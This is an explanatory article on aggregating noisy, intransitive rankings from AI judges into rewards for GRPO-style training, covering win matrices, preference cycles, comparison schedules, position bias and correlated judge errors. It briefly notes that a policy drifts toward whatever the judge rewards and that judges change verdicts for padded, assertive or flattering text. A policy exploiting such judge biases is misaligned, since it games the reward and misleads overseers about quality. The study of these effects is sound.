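# How to turn noisy and intransitive AI rankings into training rewards

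## From a judge's rankings to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model on another language model's judgments. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A second model, the judge, compares or ranks them, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the better responses more likely. The algorithm requires one number per response, but the judge often returns a ranking, and it may rank the same responses differently each time. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns those rankings into one score per response or a single ordering of the responses.

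Developers need a judge because many tasks have no answer key. A program can check a calculation, but not the quality of a research report or a piece of medical advice. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on people. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so comparisons became the usual data. Models then took over some of the comparing. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's, and crowdworkers rated the result as good as, or better than, training on the human labels. Model labels are also cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one preference label costs about 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

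### One training step

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical problems. In each step, the policy writes a response group, which is several responses to the same prompt. A judge or other evaluator assesses them, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. It then changes the policy's parameters to make every token (roughly, a word or word fragment) more probable in responses with a positive advantage and less probable in responses with a negative one. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the step small.

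Group sizes vary. Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per question. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a released model, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step, or 2,048 responses in total.

The group mean replaces a piece of machinery. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group for that expectation. Write $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ for the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group-relative advantage then comes in two versions:

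$$A_i = r_i - \bar r \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The original GRPO divides by $\sigma$; several later variants do not.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example group of eight rewards, in which six responses receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.675, gives the six good responses an advantage of +0.125 each, the seventh −0.075 and the last −0.675. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.263, gives +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. With or without the division, the response with 0.6 becomes less likely because most of its group scored higher, even though the judge found little wrong with it. If all eight had received 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

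Dividing by $\sigma$ changes which prompts count most. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group with four correct answers out of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so division doubles every advantage. With one correct answer out of eight, $\sigma$ is about 0.33, so division roughly triples them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a very small $\sigma$ can make the updates unstable. If an AI judge scores eight nearly identical responses between 0.79 and 0.80, division makes that trivial spread as large as a real difference between responses.

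### Absolute scores and comparisons

A judge can evaluate responses in three formats. In pointwise judging, it sees one response and gives it an absolute score, such as 1 to 7, or a verdict on each item of a checklist. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise judging, it sees several responses at once and ranks them. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from six for four responses to 120 for sixteen, but the training recipe of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still has a judge compare every pair of responses to each prompt. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses listwise judging, training a model to read a set of responses together and output their order.

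*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) gives three reasons why pointwise scores work poorly as rewards for long, open-ended writing. First, a judge has to combine many qualities into one score, and a 7 for one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 for another. Second, responses to the same prompt tend to receive similar scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Third, as training goes on, the policy masters whatever is easiest to score, so scores cluster at the top of the scale while subtler faults go uncorrected.

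Calibration across prompts matters little for GRPO, which discards the group's mean and keeps only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The judge therefore needs to separate responses within a group. Zhang and colleagues measured how much separation a pointwise judge provides when it marks responses against a checklist. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight of their settings. Policies trained on the finer scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, though the scores themselves were not consistently more accurate.

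*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for comparisons. The researchers trained two reward models from the same base model on the same preference data, one to score a single response and the other to write out a judgment of two. The second was clearly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks, but most of its lead disappeared in training, when the probability it assigned to its own verdict was used as the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the use of that probability, which tends to collapse once a model has reasoned its way to a verdict and no longer measures how much better one response is. When they rewarded responses according to comparisons instead, the trained policy's result on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

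Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They trained a policy to write research reports and varied only how judgments became rewards. The untrained policy scored 32.13 on their benchmark. GRPO with a single absolute score per response reached 38.60 after one pass through the training data but fell back to 32.14 after the second. Win rates from pairwise comparisons gave 50.57, and the best version of their tournament, in which small sets of responses compete over several rounds, gave 55.09. But one method that used absolute checklist scores, with a different normalization, reached 50.71, about the same as the win rates. The same model also served as judge in training and as grader in these tests, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that model's preferences, although Yang and colleagues report that the tournament also worked with other judges.

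There is also serious evidence in favor of absolute scores over pairwise comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses on which a judge had already stated a preference, rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked the judge again. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. In a second test, both responses followed their instructions equally well. Judges gave both the same absolute score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but judges that could declare a tie in a direct comparison did so in only 2% to 7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a related fault in two small OpenAI models. The average scores they gave to two sets of responses did not differ significantly, but the models still picked winners when comparing responses directly.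 On many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

A comparison produces a difference between two responses even when they don't differ in a way that matters. A pointwise judge can correctly give equal scores to equally good responses, but if it does so when one is better, GRPO has nothing to learn from. The case for using comparisons in training therefore rests more on GRPO's need for scores that differ than on comparisons giving better verdicts in general. One comparison is weak evidence, so developers ask the judge more than once. Repetition can average out random changes in its verdict, but not a consistent preference for assertive prose.

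### Nine rankings of four responses

Suppose a policy has written four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and a developer has collected nine rankings of them, best first:

| Number of rankings | Order |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |

Most aggregation rules do not need the rankings themselves, only the number of times each response stood above each other one. The table of those counts is the win matrix. A stands above B in the first group of four rankings and in the last two, which makes six; B stands above A in the remaining three. Doing this for every pair gives the full matrix, in which each cell counts the rankings that place the row's response above the column's:

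| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | – | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

D is the worst, since each of the others beats it 9–0. The other three are harder to place because their majorities form a preference cycle, in which A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2, and C beats A 5–4. Each individual ranking is a consistent order, and the cycle appears only when we add the rankings up.

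A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority. If one exists, it is the obvious choice for the highest reward. There is none here, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

The Kendall tau distance is a standard measure of how far apart two whole rankings are. It counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The orders A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D differ on two pairs, A and B and A and C, so their distance is 2. With four responses, the largest possible distance is 6, between an order and its reverse. Any two of the three orders in the example are exactly 2 apart, so none of them is more central than the others.

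A cycle is a problem for training because numbers cannot form one. If A's reward exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's, whatever the judge thought of that pair. The same limit applies to the most widely used statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score $s$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

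Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the win probabilities. No choice of scores can make A the favourite over B, B over C and C over A. Any reward for this group must override at least one majority or give some of the three responses equal rewards, and the aggregation rule determines which. That choice affects the advantages, and so which responses the policy becomes more likely to write.

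### What the aggregation is for

Before choosing a rule, a developer has to decide what the nine rankings represent. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) distinguishes two views of voting that apply directly to judges. In the first, some candidates really are better than others, each vote is a noisy report of the true order, and the aim is to recover that order. In the second, voters want different things, there is no true order, and the aim is a fair compromise.

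The example fits either view. If the developer gave one judge the same instructions nine times, the rankings are repeated measurements. Since a true order contains no cycle, at least one of the three majorities is a mistake, most likely C's 5–4 win over A. If one of the two rankings that read C, A, B, D had come back as A, C, B, D, A would have won that pair 5–4, the cycle would have vanished, and A would have been the Condorcet winner. But if four rankings came from instructions to reward accuracy, three from instructions to reward clarity and two from instructions to reward brevity, each majority correctly reflects how the three standards combine. More rankings under the same instructions would not break the cycle, so someone has to decide how much each standard should count.

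*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first view, that cycles in a judge's verdicts are mainly random error, and removes the comparisons that cause the cycles. This makes the reward less noisy if the errors are random, but if the verdicts reflect different standards, it discards one of those standards as if it were noise.

A developer who is sure that a true order exists still has to choose a noise model, which is an assumption about how rankings stray from the truth. Condorcet assumed that a voter puts any two candidates in the right order with some fixed probability above one half. Under a given noise model, the best estimate is the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable, and different models lead to different voting rules. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that some common voting rules do not give the best estimate under any noise model in which the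 votes are independent and follow the same distribution. They also showed that without the requirement of independence, every rule gives the best estimate under some model, so doing so is no longer a reason to choose a rule. Nine calls to one judge share that judge's biases, so it is worth checking whether their rankings are independent.

Both aims can occur in one data set. If a developer gives a judge three sets of instructions and repeats each several times, they first have to estimate an order for each set of instructions and then find a compromise between the three orders. These two steps may need different rules.

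## Collecting the rankings and identifying the noise in them

A developer could have collected the nine rankings in the example with nine calls to the judge, each ranking all four responses. Comparing the responses two at a time would have taken six calls to cover every pair once, and 54 to cover every pair nine times. The two methods also introduce different errors into the win matrix, so the choice between them depends on more than the number of calls.

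### Comparison schedules and their cost

Comparing every pair of $n$ responses takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls. Each response faces all the others, so the number of wins is a fair score. A partial schedule skips some pairs.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a partial schedule to train agents that repair software. Each attempt either passes a set of tests or fails it, so if all eight attempts at a task fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore had the policy compare its own failed attempts, and they gave a small extra reward to those that had made more progress. As in a Swiss chess tournament, each round pairs attempts with similar numbers of wins, preferably ones that have not met before. The number of rounds is $\log_2 n$, rounded up, plus 2, but never more than $n-1$. Eight attempts need five rounds of four comparisons,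 or 20 calls instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The policy still compares all pairs in groups of fewer than five, and also in groups of six, where five rounds of three comparisons cover all 15 pairs.

The extra judging made training take about 20% longer. The smaller of their two models went from solving 31.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, to 33.2%. With random extra rewards in the same range, it solved 30.9%, so the comparisons carried information. Wu and colleagues did not train a version with all pairs, so their results don't show whether the eight skipped comparisons mattered.

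A schedule can also pair responses at random. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used a random schedule to pick the best of 20 candidate programs, without any training. Each candidate was compared with four others, for a total of 40 comparisons out of a possible 190. A candidate chosen at random was correct on 61% of the problems, the top-ranked candidate on 72%, and a perfect selector would have reached 83%. About a fifth of the comparisons therefore recovered half of the possible gain. In any partial schedule, responses face different opponents, and wins over weak opponents should count for less than wins over strong ones. *OpenDeepThink* therefore fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which account for opponents' strength, instead of counting wins.

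Tournament-GRPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, saves calls by dropping the losers after each round. The program shuffles eight responses, splits them into pairs and asks the judge to pick the winner of each pair. Winners receive one point and go on to the next round. The three rounds have four, two and one comparisons, so a tournament takes seven calls. At the end, four responses have no points, two have one, one has two, and the champion has three. The result of a single tournament depends heavily on the luck of the draw, since the second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring no points. The program therefore runs several tournaments with new draws, adds up the points and rescales the totals to range from 0 to 1.

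Three tournaments take 21 calls per prompt, compared with 28 for all pairs. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, they cut training time from 88.59 to 67.77 hours. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained with tournaments scored 52.28 on the research-report benchmark, compared with 46.25 for the policy trained with all pairs.

That gain is uncertain because it comes from a single training run of each method. Four tournaments, which used the same 28 calls as all pairs, scored only 46.33 at the same stage. After the second pass, three tournaments had fallen to 47.81, while all pairs had risen to 50.57 and four tournaments to 55.04. When a different model graded the policies from the first pass, the lead of three tournaments over all pairs shrank to 3.2 points. On a set of medical questions, all pairs came out slightly ahead, 51.69 to 51.56. The evidence does support the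 weaker conclusion that skipping comparisons did no visible harm, since every tested number of tournaments beat all pairs under the second grader.

The number of calls can also be a poor guide to training time. Training took 59.65 hours with the tournament and an average of 11.48 hours with the methods that scored responses separately, even though one tournament needs seven calls per prompt and scoring eight responses separately needs eight.

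Ranking the whole group in a single prompt takes only one call and gives a verdict on every pair, with no contradictions among the verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as accurate this way as on separate pairs. Its lists put 86.8% of the pairs from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, in the order that human raters preferred. When the prompt asked for a verdict on every pair before the list, accuracy fell to 83.7%. In software repair, Wu and colleagues judged all attempts at a task together and saw no clear improvement, though they did not tune the method.

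| Calls for one pass | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Swiss-style rounds | 6 | 20 | 48 |
| Four random opponents each | – | 16 | 32 |
| One knockout tournament | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| One prompt for the whole group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Five sources of error

Whichever schedule a developer picks, the judge will make mistakes, and the remedy depends on where they come from.

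| Source of error | Repeating the same call | Shuffling the responses | Adding a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | Reduces it | No better than repeating | Reduces it, like any extra call |
| Position of the responses | No effect | Reduces it | Helps only if the second judge favours other positions |
| Wording of the prompt | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the second judge reacts differently |
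| Small differences in quality | Reduces it slowly | Removes only the part due to position | Reduces it slowly |
| Biases present in every call | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the second judge lacks the bias |

**Random variation.** *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models make each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that comparison. Roughly three in ten comparisons gave the same verdict every time, but in 28% of them, more than one in five verdicts went against the majority. The study shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so the 13.6% probably includes some position effects. On average, the majority verdict from 11 calls was enough to match the majority verdict from all 50 with 95% probability; the least stable comparisons needed 15.

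*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports even less stable judges. It measures agreement across three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A common standard is 0.8. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.51.

Developers can suppress this variation by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to 0. The verdicts are then repeatable, but they can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. The two with the strongest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement.

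**Position bias.** Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, 8 for GPT-5.4 and less than 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models from the same company can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 12.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 0.2. More calls won't average out this bias if the order never changes.

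In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the judge's prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though the test used only ten questions. Repeating a single prompt can't reveal this, so a developer can spread the calls over several wordings, as long as they all ask for the same qualities.

**Small differences in quality.** Repeating a comparison helps least when two responses are close in quality, which is where a developer needs it most. If calls are independent and the judge is right 90% of the time on an easy pair, the majority of nine calls is right 99.9% of the time. If the judge is right 55% of the time on a close pair, nine calls raise that only to 62%. Swiss-style schedules deliberately match responses with similar records because their order is still uncertain, but the judge also errs most on these pairs.

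**Shared biases.** A judge may favor long answers, or make the same factual error about the subject, in every call. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested often changed their pairwise verdicts after the researchers padded or embellished the losing response. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns ordinary benchmark answers under one set of instructions and the second concerns text altered to win. Training is closer to the second case, because the policy moves toward whatever the judge rewards, so a low correlation before training is only weak evidence that length won't distort the rewards.

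### How many independent votes the calls are worth

Nine calls to one judge are not nine independent votes. To see what they are worth, divide the judge's error into a part that all calls share and a part that is new in each call. Let $v$ be the variance of one call's error and $r$ the fraction of it that comes from the shared part. This $r$ is also the correlation between the errors of any two calls. Averaging $n$ calls divides the variance of the new part by $n$ and leaves the shared part as it was, so the average has variance

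$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right) = v\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

An average of $m$ independent calls would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent calls:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At $r = 0.3$, nine calls are worth 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent calls. Eighteen calls are worth only about 3, and no number of calls is worth more than $1/r$, or about 3.3. At $r = 0.95$, which is plausible for a judge that repeats itself at temperature 0, nine calls are worth about 1.05.

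This correlation weakens the evidence in the win matrix. In the example, B beats C 7–2. If the nine rankings are independent, that result is 1.7 standard deviations from an even split. At $r = 0.3$, it is only 0.9 away, a gap that chance would often produce. The 9–0 results against D fall from 3.0 standard deviations to 1.6.

Using different models as judges should lower $r$, but their errors can still be correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority of 100 human answers as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could raise that to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than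 one such case on average. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Weighting the judges by reliability barely helped, even when Kohli gave the weighting method the correct answers. The panel was worth a similar 2.0 votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same thing on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, made ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated across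 providers as among three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did not help.

The errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second set of pairs about safety, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak judges seem to be worth adding when the strong ones are less accurate.

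A developer who repeats calls to one model should expect a higher $r$ than these correlations between different models. Hossain and colleagues provide a hint of how much higher. They trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Measuring $r$ requires some comparisons with trusted answers, because calls can agree by all being correct as well as by making the same error.

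### Shuffling the responses

Shuffling the responses before each call is the easiest way to lower $r$. If the order is fixed, any advantage of being listed first goes to the same response in every call and becomes part of the shared error. Shuffling spreads this advantage across the responses, so it mostly averages out, although no single call becomes more accurate.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, built a method on this idea and called it permutation self-consistency. Earlier work had sampled many answers to one reasoning problem and taken the most common one. Tang and colleagues adapted this to rankings, in four steps:

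1. Keep the instructions fixed and put the items in a random order.
2. Ask the model to rank them, and translate its answer back into the items' original labels.
3. Repeat with new random orders, 20 times in their experiments.
4. Return the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the rankings, known as the Kemeny ranking.

They tested it on tasks with a known answer, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value. The method raised GPT-3.5's score from 64.0 to 75.2 and GPT-4's from 83.5 to 89.6, measured by Kendall tau correlation, where 100 means a perfect order and 0 means an order unrelated to the correct one. On the sorting tasks, the combined order usually beat the best of the 20 rankings it combined. The method also improved 13 of 16 results on ranking passages by their relevance to a search query. It helped least with a model whose training had already included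 shuffled lists.

Five rankings gave 67% of the improvement that twenty did. The useful variety came from changing the order of the list. Raising the temperature to vary the rankings did not help, and on one task it did serious harm. The bias also differed between models, with GPT-3.5 tending to reverse pairs in the middle of the list and GPT-4 pairs near the end.

Tang and colleagues proved that, given enough rankings, the method finds the true order if some part of each ranking is correct and the rest is random. A preference for long answers breaks that assumption. It moves the same responses up in every shuffle, so the method will converge on the wrong order.

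A ranking method can pick winners equally often from every position in a list and still be unreliable, so equal win rates are not enough to show that shuffling has worked. Bito, Ren and He (2026) showed this in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They had three small open models rank films and books for users, with 20 different input orders for every list. They computed each ranking directly from the model's probabilities, so only the input order could change the result. For lists of 25 items, the average Kendall tau correlation between two rankings of the same list was 0.58 to 0.70. A value of 0.64, the middle of that range, means that the two rankings put 18% of all pairs in opposite orders. Such reversals can create cycles.

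Bito and colleagues then compared three remedies. Combining three shuffled rankings raised the correlation between rankings of the same list to between 0.72 and 0.80. Asking only for the best item, removing it, reshuffling the rest and asking again raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83, but required 25 calls in sequence. The third remedy estimated in advance how each position affects the model's first choice and corrected for it. In the case they plotted, this made the positions nearly equal. It also placed a relevant item in the top five most often. But the correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.12, which means that two runs on the same items produced almost unrelated orders.

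If a policy were trained on such rankings, its rewards would depend mostly on the order in which the judge saw the responses. The better test is therefore to rank the same group in several orders and count the pairs whose relative ranking changes. The instability may be milder in training, because response groups are usually shorter than these lists and judges are usually larger than these models, but these experiments don't show how much milder.

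### Using the judge's whole distribution

A single verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each. Developers usually record only the more likely answer, so a 51% and a 99% probability of "A" both count as one win for A. If they record the probability instead, they add 0.51 or 0.99 of a win to the win matrix.

The difference matters most when a developer asks the judge to compare A and B in both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when B comes first. Counting verdicts gives each one win, so neither is preferred. Averaging the probabilities gives A a 60% chance, because the judge favored A more strongly in the first order than it favored B in the second. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with a strong position bias,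 and allowed it to declare ties. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict.

Across four judge models and several formats, the average of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from breaking false ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right response in 72% of those. Listwise judging gained less. Its accuracy on MT-Bench hardly changed, but the squared error of its predicted preferences fell from 0.168 to 0.133, so the probabilities better reflected how strongly people preferred one response.

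Asking the judge to reason first can destroy this information by collapsing the probabilities, as *RRC* described. The spread of GPT-4o's separate scores was more than twice as large without written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues averaged the distribution of scores, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. However, small models often needed the reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measured agreement with benchmark labels, not the quality of a policy trained on the results.

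If a judge answers without reasoning, the probabilities from one call show how often it would give each answer if the same call were repeated indefinitely. A developer with access to those probabilities can therefore use all nine calls for different orders and wordings.

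## Testing whether preference cycles are noise

The cycle among A, B and C may come from random error or from a conflict between standards. If random error were the only cause, a developer could predict how often cycles should appear and how quickly they should vanish as the judge repeats its comparisons, then check those predictions.

### Cycles under pure noise

Suppose three responses have a true order, the judge compares each pair separately, and each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. The judge may get both pairs of neighbors right and the outer pair wrong, or both pairs of neighbors wrong and the outer pair right. Together these have probability

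$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.7$, this is 21%. It never exceeds 25%, the rate for a judge that flips a coin.

Taking the majority of several independent verdicts on each pair makes the result more accurate, so cycles become rarer:

| Chance that one verdict is right | Cycles with 1 verdict per pair | With 9 | With 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 24% | 21% |
| 70% | 21% | 9% | 2% |
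| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A developer can therefore test for noise by repeating the comparisons and tracking the share of triplets with a majority cycle. Cycles that persist as the repeats accumulate point to shared bias or real structure. The test needs many repeats when responses are nearly equal. In the first row, lowering the cycle rate to 9% takes about 160 verdicts per pair. In the example, C would have to keep beating A at the same 5–4 rate over 324 independent rankings before the result was two standard deviations from an even split.

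A cycle that reappears when the comparisons are repeated may still be meaningless. Suppose a judge always prefers the response it reads first, and a program always presents the pairs as A then B, B then C, and C then A. The judge will produce the same cycle every time. Presenting each pair in both orders removes the cycle.

How often noise produces cycles also depends on how the developer collects the verdicts. If a judge ranks all three responses together at random nine times, the majority preferences form a cycle 7.8% of the time, compared with 25% when the judge compares each pair separately at random.

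Group size matters even more, because larger groups contain more triplets. When each pair is compared separately, a group of four contains at least one cycle with probability $3x - 2x^2$, where $x = p(1-p)$. A judge that is right 97.7% of the time would produce cycles in 7% of groups of four, 38% of groups of eight and 91% of groups of sixteen.

### How often judges produce cycles

Liu and colleagues measured the cycle incidence rate, the share of groups whose verdicts contain at least one cycle. Each group had four responses from RewardBench 2, one good and three worse. The judges compared every pair in a group, and ties counted as no verdict. The judges' rates were between 5% and 9%, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%. When the prompt for one judge, Qwen3-32B, was reworded, its rate varied from 2.3% to 6.7%, partly because some wordings produced more ties.

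These rates are much lower than one would expect from how often the judges err. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B picked the good response in 85.7% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, about a third of the groups would have contained a cycle, or slightly fewer allowing for ties, but only 6.7% did. Most of its errors must have been of kinds that create no cycle, such as putting a whole group in a consistent but wrong order or reversing two neighbors. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

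Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied triplets of responses that language models had written to AlpacaEval instructions. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each compare every pair in a triplet, twice in each order. They averaged each judge's probabilities and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. A triplet counted as non-transitive if no ranking, even one with ties, fit all three results. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, a tie between A and C is a violation, though not a cycle.

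GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that voting theorists have long known that cycles are common among nearly equal alternatives. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in strength. But most of these violations depended on ties. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's never exceeded 2%. This roughly agrees with Liu and colleagues' result. A group of four contains four triplets, so cycles in 5% to 9% of groups correspond to about 2% to 3% of triplets.

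Counting violations treats a 51% preference like a 99% one, so Xu and colleagues also measured "soft non-transitivity deviation". In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, A should beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but the rate is well below the prediction. The measure is the average gap between each pair's observed rate and the rate predicted from the other two pairs, calculated with a standard distance between probability distributions. For GPT-4-Turbo, it rose from 0.112 for clearly different models to 0.143 for similar ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it stayed near 0.26.

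Position bias accounts for part of this non-transitivity. In comparisons of the similar models, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three of its preferences on 217 instructions when the order of the responses was reversed. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of these instructions, compared with 67 of the other 588. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's non-transitivity, because opposite verdicts often averaged out to a tie.

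But preferences that stay the same when the response order is reversed also tend to be between the responses that differ most, so these figures do not prove that position bias caused the violations. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before answering, the number of instructions with stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number with non-transitive preferences also rose, from 68 to 153, which suggests another cause.

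Even mild non-transitivity can change a ranking. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. A training reward based on the win rate against a single reference response would likewise depend on which reference was chosen.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between the 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all instructions and both response orders. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but less so for training, which needs a separate reward for each response to each prompt.

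Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a far higher figure in *ELSPR*. When Qwen2.5-Max compared responses from seven models in both orders, 68% of the responses belonged to a non-transitive set. To find these sets, they drew an arrow between two responses for each clear preference and a two-way arrow if the verdict changed with the order. A set is non-transitive if you can follow the arrows from any response in it to any other, unless all its members are tied.

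This measure can be high without any cycle of clear preferences. Suppose the true order is A, C, B, and the judge can tell A from B but not C from either. Its verdicts on C flip with the order of presentation, so the arrows connect all three. Yu and colleagues compare this to a person who can't distinguish neighboring shades on a color gradient.

| Study | Compared together | What counts | Rate |
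|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 3 responses | Instructions whose results fit no order, ties included | 4.0–8.5% |
| The same, without the tie band | 3 responses | Instructions whose results fit no order | 0.25–2.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, several judges | 4 responses | Groups with at least one cycle | 5–9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | 7 responses | Responses in a non-transitive set | 68% |

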